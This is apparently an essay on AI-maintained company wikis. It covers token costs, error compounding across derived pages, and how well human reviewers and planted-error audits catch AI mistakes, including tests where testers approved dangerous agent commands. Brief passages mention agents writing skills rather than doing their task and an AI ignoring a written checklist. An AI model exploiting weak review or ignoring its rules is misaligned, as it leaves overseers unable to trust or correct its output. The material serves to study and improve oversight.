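The usual argument for write-back is that if the AI saves an answer that took effort to work out, the next related question should take fewer tokens. *Knowledge Compounding* tested this with four questions about the agent software OpenClaw and its developer, Peter Steinberger. The AI first turned a manual of about 65,000 characters into a wiki, then answered the questions in order and saved whatever it judged worth keeping. The table compares the tokens used by this method, by ordinary retrieval, and by giving a model the whole manual every time.

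| Question | Write-back | Retrieval | Whole manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who developed OpenClaw, and what else has he worked on? | 12,000 | 3,400 | 70,000 |
| 2. What else has he worked on? | 3,000 | 3,400 | 70,000 |
| 3. Question 2 again, after a restart | 28,000 | 3,400 | 95,000 |
| 4. What was he doing before he joined OpenAI? | 4,000 | 3,400 | 70,000 |
| Total | 47,000 | 13,600 | 305,000 |

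Write-back used about three and a half times as many tokens as retrieval. The retrieval figures are estimates from typical settings, but a trial on another document came within 9% of them. More reuse wouldn't close the gap, because even a question answered directly from a saved page used about as many tokens as retrieval. In a simulation of 30 days with ten questions a day on closely related topics, write-back used 3.92 million tokens and retrieval used 1.02 million. Write-back cost roughly 6 cents a question and retrieval 1.4 cents, both small enough that the accuracy of the answers should matter more to a company.

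The paper provides little evidence on that. It lists a human quality score among its measures but reports no scores. The AI answered the second question from the page it had saved after the first. When asked the same thing again after the restart, it decided that the wiki was insufficient, searched the web and found six facts that the wiki lacked, including Steinberger's move to OpenAI, which casts doubt on its second answer. The fourth question then took less work because the AI had added those facts, but they came from new sources. Only the second question therefore tests the AI's use of its own earlier output, and it repeats half of the first.

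*Knowledge Compounding* replies that the extra tokens bought something lasting, namely one new page and five added facts. It proposes treating them as an investment, in the way that accountants treat some software development costs. Its model tracks coverage, H, the share of the needed information that the wiki already holds:

new H = H + α(1 − H)p

Here α sets how much of the missing information each question adds, and p is higher when the questions cover only a few topics. With the simulation's values for closely related topics (α = 0.18, p = 0.9), one question raises coverage from 5% to about 20%.

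Coverage in this model can only rise, and the equation has no term for wrong or outdated pages. The paper claims that such wikis gain value with age, which is hard to reconcile with how quickly the ATLAS wiki became outdated. The AI's rules also require it to answer a repeated question from the saved page, so if the page is wrong, the AI will give the same wrong answer each time.

### Learning from recorded attempts

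The evidence for having an AI write pages from its own earlier output is better where the AI can find out whether it succeeded. In *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026), an AI worked in rounds and kept a wiki about its own attempts at tasks with known answers, such as spreadsheet work, web searches and mathematics. The aim was to produce better skills, which are files of instructions for a particular kind of task.

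1. An agent attempts a set of training tasks, and the system keeps an unaltered record of every attempt.
2. A second agent studies some of the successes and failures. It writes wiki pages about recurring mistakes and useful strategies, or patches the existing ones.
3. A third agent reads the wiki and any records it needs, then proposes one new skill or one change to an existing skill.
4. The first agent tries a separate set of tasks with the proposed skill. The system keeps the change only if the score beats the best so far.
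5. The system adds the proposal and its result to the wiki, even if it rejected the change.

Tang and colleagues then tested the finished skills on tasks that the loop had never used. The skills raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score across five benchmarks from 49.5% to 68.1%, and Qwen-3.6-27B's from 39.4% to 63.3%. The wiki accounted for much of the gain. On four of the benchmarks, Gemini averaged 63.7% with skills developed using the wiki and 48.7% with skills developed without it.

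The AI wrote about eight proposals in each run, and only two or three passed the test in the fourth step. Some of the rejected changes were probably harmless, since the test also rejected changes that left the score the same. The system didn't test the wiki pages this way, and it never removed them. But the agent that did the final tasks didn't read the wiki, so a mistaken page could affect it only through a skill that had passed the test.

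A skill that helps one model can harm another. Spreadsheet skills developed by the small Qwen-3.5-4B cut Gemini's score from 50.5% to 18.1%, partly because they prescribed simple workarounds that Gemini didn't need. This is another reason to retest written rules after changing models.

Repeated rewriting gradually removes detail from an AI's own notes, as it does from other pages. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) calls this "context collapse" and recommends small, structured additions and corrections instead. It reports gains over other methods of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial tasks. WikiSkill's patches follow the same principle. But patching only protects what is already in the notes, whether or not it is true.

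### Instructions written without a test

An AI can also write instructions before it has attempted a task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 87 professional tasks, comparing agents working without skills, with skills curated by human experts, and with skills they had written themselves just before starting.

| Agent | Tasks passed without skills | Change with curated skills (points) | Change with self-written skills (points) |
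|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Li and colleagues examined the agents' logs and found three reasons for the losses. Sometimes the agents never opened the skills they had written, sometimes they wrote skills instead of working on the task, and sometimes they followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong. Only the last problem is likely to occur in a wiki, where the AI has usually finished answering before it saves a page.

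The benchmark favours curated skills somewhat, because its creators dropped tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. That doesn't explain why self-written skills did worse than none. Self-written skills gave no average benefit in either version of the benchmark, but the size of the loss is uncertain. *SoK* (2026) reports that the earlier version found an average loss of only 1.3 points across seven combinations of agent and model, and calls for independent replication. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that the set of tasks and some of the instructions changed between versions, so the two results can't show that the problem has grown.

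Many software projects contain something closer to a wiki page, a file called AGENTS.md that introduces the project to coding agents. An AI can write this file after reading the code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from lesser-known projects whose developers had written their own files. AI-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points in the first group and 2 points in the second, differences that could easily be chance, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which could also be chance, but they did significantly better than the AI-written ones (p = 0.038).

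A likely explanation is that an AI-written overview repeats what the agent can find in the code, while a developer can add a convention that appears nowhere else. The evidence is modest and may not apply outside coding. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents that had no file, the full file, or a set of wiki pages to open when needed, and found no difference in success. The agents failed because they couldn't write the code correctly, so more knowledge of the project didn't help. When someone looks up a refund limit, however, a single missing fact can decide the answer.

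### False claims that return as input

When an AI reads its own earlier pages, it may repeat a false claim without believing it. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four models write five rounds of short articles about 12 disputed facts, such as whether NASA held a briefing in Washington or Houston. Each writer received 12 items, of which six gave the false version and two gave the true one. From the third round, another two were either AI articles from the previous round or more outside material, and Liu compared the results.

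In the last round, 85 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when the writers had only outside material, and 92 did when the inputs included AI articles. But the number that endorsed the claim fell from 22 to 14. A typical sentence was "Most community posts place the event in Houston", which doesn't endorse the claim but still gives the next writer the wrong city.

The rise in false claims is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the outside material was false by design, which explains why the error was so common even without AI articles. Six of the seven additional articles came from one model, Kimi-K2.6, and a second AI that marked the articles found a rise only for Kimi. Endorsement fell more broadly, in three of the four models under either marker. A company's sources are mostly true, so it should expect far fewer repeated errors, but cautious wording won't stop the errors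 it does have from spreading.

Liu also removed the false detail from the earlier AI articles and left the rest of the material unchanged. Across two trials, 71 of 96 new articles repeated the error without rejecting it when the detail was left in, and 72 of 96 did so when it was removed. The writers could still find the detail in the other items. Correcting one derived page in a wiki may likewise achieve little if the AI still reads another page with the same mistake.

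A correction should also make clear that the old information no longer holds. If the database page reads "some notes give 30 June as the end of support", a later AI may treat that date as still possible. The page should state that the supplier's second notice replaced 30 June with 31 March.

### How errors add up over several steps

Even without misleading sources, small error rates add up. Suppose that whenever the AI derives a claim from an earlier text, it gets the claim right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, a claim n steps from its source is right with probability 0.97ⁿ. The software company's pages might form a chain like this:

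| Steps from the supplier's notice | Page | Chance that the claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summary of the notice | 97% |
| 2 | Database page | 94% |
| 3 | Saved answer on services at risk | 91% |
| 4 | List of risks for the spring | 89% |
| 5 | Briefing for new engineers | 86% |

A new engineer can't tell from the briefing's style that its claims are less reliable than those in the summary. If the AI had reread the notice while writing the briefing, the claim would have been one step from its source, and its chance of being right would have returned to 97%.

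An AI is more likely to make an error when it combines claims than when it passes one along. If a conclusion depends on three claims, each two steps from its own source, the AI has to get six derivations and the final inference right. At 97% accuracy per step, the chance of that is 0.97⁷, or about 81%.

The 97% is an assumption, and real rates depend on the claim, since copying a date is easier than deciding which services it affects. An AI also sometimes notices and repairs an old error. But human annotators found support for at most 86% of the cited claims in Cochran's wiki, so 97% may be too high, although an unsupported claim can still be true.

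### Why two pages that agree may prove nothing

Suppose the AI misread the notice when it wrote the summary, then copied the date from the summary to both the database page and the migration plan. An engineer who checks one page against the other will find that they agree, but this is no evidence that the date is right, because both pages took it from the same summary. If the summary has a 3% chance of being wrong and the AI copies it faithfully, there is a 3% chance that both pages are wrong.

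If two people had instead each read the notice, with independent 3% chances of misreading it, both would be wrong only 0.09% of the time (0.03 × 0.03), and they would seldom choose the same wrong date. Agreement is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Two faithful copies agree in either case. Comparing copies can reveal a copying error, because the copies would differ, but not a mistake in their shared source.

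This limits what a consistency check can find, and a careless check can introduce errors. If an engineer phones the supplier and corrects the date on one page to 31 March, while four pages based on an old summary still give 30 June, an AI that sides with the majority will undo the correction. Each page therefore needs a record of the pages and sources it came from, so that the AI counts the four old pages as one piece of evidence. Liu recommends the same for search systems, which may otherwise present many rewrites of one account as separate reports.

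### Keeping doubtful pages out of the checks

Some systems restrict which AI-written pages can serve as evidence. *Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes MemDocAgent, which writes software documentation. It writes a page for each function and class, then uses those pages to write one for each folder and one for the whole project. Where possible, it documents everything a part depends on before documenting the part itself.

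Before saving a page, the AI scores its own draft. The system also splits the draft into single claims, and a smaller model checks whether they contradict related pages. It uses only pages that scored above a set threshold, so that poor pages aren't used to judge new ones. If the average score from the two checks is too low, the AI may revise the draft up to twice.

The check for contradictions appears to help. Without it, the documentation's truthfulness score fell from 0.916 to 0.781. Bae and colleagues also asked other models to rebuild functions from the documentation alone, then ran the project's own tests on the result. Without the check, the share of functions that worked on the first try fell from 46.1% to 28.2%. But the experiment switched off the whole check, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from excluding low-scoring pages.

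The rebuilding test also gives some evidence for letting an AI write new pages from its own earlier ones. The models did better when they had the folder page as well as the function's own page, and better again when they also had the project page. The AI had written the folder and project pages mainly from its own earlier pages.

The safeguard still lets the AI use some unverified pages. A draft that still fails after its revisions enters the documentation anyway, so that every part of the project has a page, and the AI uses it when writing the folder page. This affected only 0.08% of the functions and classes. Bad pages that pass are the greater worry, because the AI supplies half of the score itself, and a high rating of its own draft can offset several contradictions. A company wiki could be stricter and let the AI use a page as evidence only if a person or an automated system has checked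 it against its sources.

### Estimates, measurements and abandoned attempts

When an AI rewrites a sentence, it can drop a "may" or the word that marks a number as an estimate. If a wiki summary of *Knowledge Compounding* left out the word "simulated", a later page could cite the paper's 30-day token totals as measurements.

The shared-wiki template in *Beyond Memory* includes a checklist for this problem, which the AI must go through before saving a page. Every number has to come from a program's actual output and be labeled with the data it covers. The AI must also record negative results truthfully.

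One project that used the template shows how such errors arise. Two researchers were building a program to answer questions from company websites, and their wiki recorded that it had answered all 20 questions about each of two manufacturers. One of them later noticed an answer that gave "prior knowledge" as its source, meaning that the model had relied on its training instead of the website. The researcher then found that the program had also counted replies such as "not visible on this page" as answers. The project had saved every reply, so the researcher could recount without repeating the experiments. The recount gave 14 answers for one manufacturer and 12 for the other. After a repair, the program answered 18 questions for each.

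A person found this error by reading the results, and an AI can ignore the checklist, as it can ignore any written rule. *Beyond Memory* doesn't compare the template with other ways of keeping notes, so it doesn't show how many errors the checklist prevents. The case is better evidence for keeping detailed records, because the recount depended on them.

The template also keeps abandoned attempts. In another project, later experiments contradicted a page's claim that a certain search design was too rigid to compete. The original page stayed, with a note pointing to the newer result, so a colleague can see what the first researcher tried and why the conclusion changed. WikiSkill similarly records rejected proposals so that the AI can avoid repeating them.

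Liu's experiment suggests that keeping a false claim on record is risky, because every later writer can still use it. A note at the top of the page rejecting the claim may not be enough, since a search can return the paragraph with the claim but without the note. The rejection should be in the same sentence as the claim or right next to it.

### When self-production is defensible

An AI can reasonably build on its own output when something outside that output, such as an independent test, can show it to be wrong. Software documentation can be checked against the running code, and WikiSkill had tasks with known answers. A support team could write 50 questions, have experienced staff confirm the answers, and check whether the AI still answers them correctly after it adds new pages. This tests only the topics the questions cover, and the AI must not see the answers when it writes the pages.

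Most pages have no such test, so every claim on them should lead back to a source. For the saved answer on services at risk, the AI should open the supplier's notice and the original list of services while writing, and cite both instead of linking only to the database page. If the page states the two facts it combines, with their dates, a reader can check the conclusion.

A saved answer can help the AI find the right sources for a later question, but it shouldn't count as evidence for another saved answer. This rule stops a chain of answers based on earlier answers from growing, but it requires some extra reading.

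Some pages can meet neither condition. For example, an AI might conclude from its own summaries of support calls that customers leave mainly because of price. There is no ready test for this conclusion, and it can be traced only to the AI's earlier impressions. The AI should go back to the calls, or record the idea as an untested guess that no other page may cite. If nobody is likely to read the page, the AI needn't save it, because working out the answer again from current sources may cost only a cent or two.

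## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Few pages come with a test that could prove them wrong, so most proposals for controlling an AI that maintains a knowledge base rely on a person to read what it writes. Requiring that person's approval protects readers only if the reviewer notices mistakes. There is little direct evidence on how well reviewers do this for wikis. The best evidence comes from programming, medicine and science, where people already check large amounts of machine output.

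### Review when output triples

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of change requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 change requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI was writing about 90% of the requests. The average developer produced twice as many as before and the whole company 3.1 times as many, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

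| Share of change requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the volume had tripled, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more requests than before (0.21 × 3.1 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 1.67). But the number of requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 9).

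Reviewers also checked AI code at least as closely as human code. Among requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The most likely reason that review became thinner is therefore the volume of requests.

Human review is under similar strain in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most change requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. Such requests went through faster and with less scrutiny when they came from developers who didn't own the code than when they came from core members. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code with fewer human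 comments per line.

The company's code didn't obviously get worse. The share of requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss defects nobody has found yet.

This reassurance doesn't apply to prose. Bad code often fails a test or crashes, and then someone has to fix it, but a wrong refund limit in a wiki causes no visible failure. A wiki could therefore have very few reversals because nobody has noticed the errors. The growing load on reviewers probably does apply to prose, because it depends on how fast people can read. A sentence about refunds is easier to understand than a change to billing software, but the reviewer still has to open the contract to check that it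 is true.

### How often people say yes

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was designed to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, perhaps because plans come up less often and let them see whether the whole job is what they wanted.

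Anthropic also ran a more direct test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and, partway through, swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that it had missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

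Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't hurt them. Software can recognise a dangerous command from its text, but it can't tell a wrong date in a wiki from a right one that way. Even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The fall from 17% to 5% is the most worrying result for a wiki, because an AI that processes a few documents can easily ask for 50 approvals in a day.

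People may also turn off approval requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience.

Clinicians treat AI drafts of their own messages differently. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 Dutch-speaking clinicians sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the AI's draft in 58% of cases and kept more than a tenth of its text in only 43% of those, or about a quarter of all messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited them. Clinicians know the patient and send the reply themselves, whereas someone approving their fortieth wiki change of the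 day may know neither the subject nor the page's readers.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: following wrong advice and missing a problem that the machine didn't flag.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Expertise helped, but the share for very experienced readers still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

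Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one from the AI. In 29, the AI led them to correct a mistake. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the mammogram results, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right. The experts also formed a view before they saw the AI's answer, which reduced over-reliance in other research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. Time pressure didn't make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

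Laboratory studies may well exaggerate the problem, too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine had paid online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In a randomised trial of a medical chatbot, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors' notes were nearly indistinguishable whether or not they had the chatbot's help, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying from it. So a page owner checking her own subject should do better than the mammogram results suggest, but an employee assigned to clear a queue of unfamiliar pages is in much the same position as the paid online workers.

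In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a task close to wiki review. They had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for any figure they marked as wrong. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who liked it, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor.

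A wiki's review screen should make rejection as easy as approval. If a reviewer who doubts a date has to rewrite the paragraph herself, she has a reason to decide the date is probably fine. She could instead send the paragraph back to the AI or the page owner with one click. The screen should also show the relevant source passage beside the changed sentence. People defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that an AI's explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make its output easy to check.

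Human review can work well under good conditions. *For the record* reports that it cut clinically significant errors in clinical notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The clinicians who write such notes have normally been in the room and can compare the draft with what they remember. Even so, they found omissions hard to spot, and wiki reviewers who haven't read the source will find them even harder to spot.

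### Invented references in scientific papers

A reference in a scientific paper is about the easiest kind of claim to check, because the cited work either exists or doesn't. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched large bibliographic databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references failed to match even before language models came into wide use, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the study counted only the increase in failures since then. It estimates that four collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

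Most invented references remained in papers after moderation and after journal publication. About 78.8% of those in papers submitted to arXiv, a site for papers that journals have not yet reviewed, survived its moderation. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology papers from a similar site to the journals that published them and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions.

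The audit shows what gets through when a check is easy but nobody has the job of doing it, not that a person who looks up a reference will miss a fake. ArXiv's moderators don't systematically audit references, and a peer reviewer may assume that the authors have checked them. Most affected papers also contained a few fakes among many real references. If one of 40 references is invented, a reviewer who looks up three at random has a 7.5% chance of finding it.

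A script can do this check in a wiki as well as in a journal. The audit didn't count real sources that fail to support the sentence citing them. Zhao and colleagues expect errors to be more common in corporate knowledge bases than in science, because companies have no index where they can look up a claim about, say, their own refund policy.

### How long the checking takes

Suppose the AI processes five sources a day and changes 15 pages for each, the upper end of Karpathy's estimate. A reviewer who spends one minute on each page would need 75 minutes a day, or more than six hours in a five-day week.

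In one minute, a reviewer can read a short diff but can rarely open the source and find the right passage. In a simulation described in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that pace, 75 pages a day would take more than five and a half hours. A company that allows 75 minutes for the job in effect accepts that its reviewer won't open most of the sources, even if its records show that a person approved every change.

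### How many pages to sample

Reading a random sample is a cheaper way to find out whether the AI is making many mistakes. If a share p of its pages contain an error, the chance that n randomly chosen pages are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, that has to be no more than 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of pages contain an error, n is 299 pages, and if 5% do, it is 59. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If she notices only half of them, she will spot errors on 2.5% of pages when 5% contain one, so she needs to check 119 pages. The last column of the table assumes that she catches 13.6% of errors, which is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught.

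| Pages with an error | Reviewer notices all errors | Notices half | Notices 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 pages | 598 pages | 2,202 pages |
| 5% | 59 pages | 119 pages | 440 pages |

A careful reviewer can therefore learn more from 59 pages than a careless one can from 400. The formula also requires a random sample, so it doesn't apply if the reviewer picks pages that look interesting or the AI picks pages it rated as high-confidence.

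Sampling measures the error rate but leaves most of the errors in place. At 75 pages a day, the AI changes 1,500 pages in 20 working days. If 1% are wrong, that is 15 pages, and a sample of 299 will contain about three of them. The other 12 stay in the wiki unless a reviewer notices a pattern in those three, such as the AI repeatedly confusing two products, and searches for other cases.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

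A company can't tell from its approval records whether its reviewer notices half the errors or one in seven. It can find out by planting errors, as Anthropic did when it swapped in the dangerous command, and it could run a similar test on a wiki.

1. Someone other than the reviewer copies some real pending changes and puts one mistake in each.
2. The altered copies go into the queue unmarked, spread over several weeks.
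3. The software withdraws each copy as soon as the reviewer decides on it, so that no reader sees it.
4. The share of planted errors that the reviewer caught is an estimate of the share of real ones she catches.

Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors and also finds nine real ones. If the real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were probably 15 (9 ÷ 0.6), and she missed six. This estimate is rough because only 20 errors were planted. Her true catch rate could be from about 36% to 81%, which would mean between 11 and 25 real errors.

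The result depends heavily on which errors people plant. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers of scientific manuscripts, has useful examples. One planted error changes a speed-up from 2.25 times to 2.5 times in the introduction but not in the results. Another changes the claim that a method "performs comparably" to earlier ones to a claim that it "consistently surpasses" them.

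In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI reviewing systems. The models caught nearly all of his first, more obvious set of errors, so he had to make them harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. For example, he removed the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. The best system caught 71 of the 100 harder errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. A company that tests its reviewer by planting only wrong numbers will therefore probably overestimate the reviewer, who may notice a changed refund limit but not a missing invoice condition.

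Planted errors also can't measure how often a reviewer rejects correct changes. A reviewer who rejects every change would catch all the planted errors but be useless, so the company should count mistaken rejections too.

Bodkin and colleagues propose another test, for AI research laboratories. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the work stops until they can. A manager could test a wiki reviewer in a similar way, by asking what changed in an edit she approved last week and which source it came from. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked a machine's output more carefully, so reviewers who expect such questions may review more carefully too.

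### How AI can help people look in the right place

The results so far come mostly from people checking what a machine proposed. AI can also search for likely errors and let a person decide whether they are real. This suits a large knowledge base, because people are fairly good at judging whether two statements conflict but slow to find conflicting statements among thousands of pages.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system built at Stanford to find contradictions within Wikipedia. CLAIRE takes a statement from an article, searches the rest of the encyclopedia for passages that might contradict it, and distinguishes between people or places with similar names. It then scores how likely a conflict is and shows the evidence. In one case, an article said that a French nobleman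 born in 1492 had received a dukedom in 1515, while a table elsewhere dated the title to 1492, the year of his birth.

Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. The group was small, and the gain could be smaller on an ordinary page because the researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies.

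The researchers also ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of them contradicted something else in Wikipedia. That is 3.3% of the sample, and the true figure is probably higher because CLAIRE misses some contradictions. People had to check only 44 facts instead of 700, although almost half of the 44 were false alarms.

CLAIRE would do much worse if it corrected pages by itself. It would have changed 21 facts where people could not confirm a contradiction, and even when two statements do conflict, someone has to check the original sources to learn which is right. On a harder set of facts, its score ranked an inconsistent fact above a consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Like any consistency check, it also misses a mistake that every page has copied from the same summary.

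An AI can also review a change before a person does, but systems differ greatly in how many errors they catch. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems detected 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors planted in scientific papers, while two freely available models built for reviewing detected almost no planted errors of any kind. In Litvak's test, pooling several systems worked much better than using one, because they missed different errors. But the system that caught 71 errors also made about 51 comments per paper, and nobody checked how many of those were right. If an AI reviewer raises three doubts about each of 75 changed pages, a person has 225 doubts to settle that day.

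A reviewer who gets used to such warnings may also stop reading the pages that have none. This is the second kind of automation bias, and it would make her most likely to miss the errors that the AI reviewer also misses. She should therefore regularly read some randomly chosen pages without knowing whether the AI has flagged them.

### Choosing what to read

A company with 75 minutes a day for review can use that time in several ways. In the table, the AI still changes 75 pages a day, and five minutes is enough to check a page against its source. The number of risky pages is an assumption.

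| Method | What a person reads each day | Time | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 75 pages, one minute each | 75 minutes | Errors that only the source would reveal |
| By risk | 10 risky pages, five minutes each | 50 minutes | Errors in changes classed as minor |
| Random sample | 5 pages, five minutes each | 25 minutes | Most errors on the other 70 pages |
| After publication | Any of these selections, once the change is live | The same | Harm done before the review |

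Reviewing every change is probably the safest option for an AI that changes five pages a day. At 75 pages a day, reviewers face the conditions in which Anthropic's testers did worst, with a long run of mostly harmless requests and little time for each. Review by risk concentrates on changes where a mistake would do the most harm, but on its own it gives no information about the changes it skips. If the AI starts misreading suppliers' notices and the rules class date changes as minor, reviewers will not see the resulting errors.

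Risk-based review plus a random sample takes 75 minutes, the same as glancing at every page. A reviewer who checks five random pages a day will have checked 59 within 12 working days, enough to notice a 5% error rate if she recognises the errors when she sees them. Detecting a 1% rate would take 60 working days. The sample should come from the changes that the risk rules let through, because the reviewer already reads the ones they flag.

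Reviewing a page after publication takes as long as reviewing it before, but the page doesn't have to wait for approval. This makes sense for pages that few people will open before the reviewer does. It makes less sense for a refund rule that the support desk will apply within the hour. Relying on readers to report errors instead is riskier, because people tend to find AI-polished text credible even when the polishing has removed facts.

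He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity along with output, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review. If careful review of a wiki's risky changes takes more time than anyone has, the company could have the AI process two sources a day instead of five and leave the rest in the source folder, where they can't mislead the wiki's readers.

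## What people lose when they stop writing the notes

A reviewer who has worked with a database for years may spot a wrong date without opening the supplier's notice. She probably learned some of what she knows by writing pages about the database. If an AI writes those pages instead, she can still look up the same information but may remember less of it. How much that matters depends on whether a note is valuable because people have it or because someone had to write it.

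### Handing over a task or a judgement

Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for the use of outside aids to reduce mental effort. *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026), which describes a web tool for examining one's own AI habits, points out that people have long delegated thinking to notes, calculators, maps and one another, usually with good results. A knowledge base is therefore a form of offloading even when people write it themselves. When an AI writes it, people also offload the work of making the aid.

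Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish offloading from what they call cognitive surrender. Someone who offloads gives a tool a particular task but keeps reasoning and fits the result into her own thinking, while someone who surrenders adopts the AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. An engineer who asks the AI to find every page that mentions a supplier is offloading. If she accepts its list of services at risk without looking at the evidence, she has surrendered her judgement too.

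To see how often people surrender, Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. 121 people worked alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right on the puzzles where it was set to be accurate and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. They were more confident than the people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

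The 79.8% figure exaggerates how much judgement people gave up, since many would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and telling them immediately whether they were right did not remove the effect. But solving a puzzle takes a minute, and the experiments did not measure what people remember a week later.

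### What students remember

*More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025) compared different amounts of AI help with students' note-taking. Students found fully automated notes the easiest to use and the least demanding, but understood the material worst with them. They still did worse after using the notes to revise their test answers, so in this study having the notes did not make up for not writing them. The paper suggests that the students missed the mental processing that note-taking normally involves. People may also find their own notes easier to navigate than someone else's.

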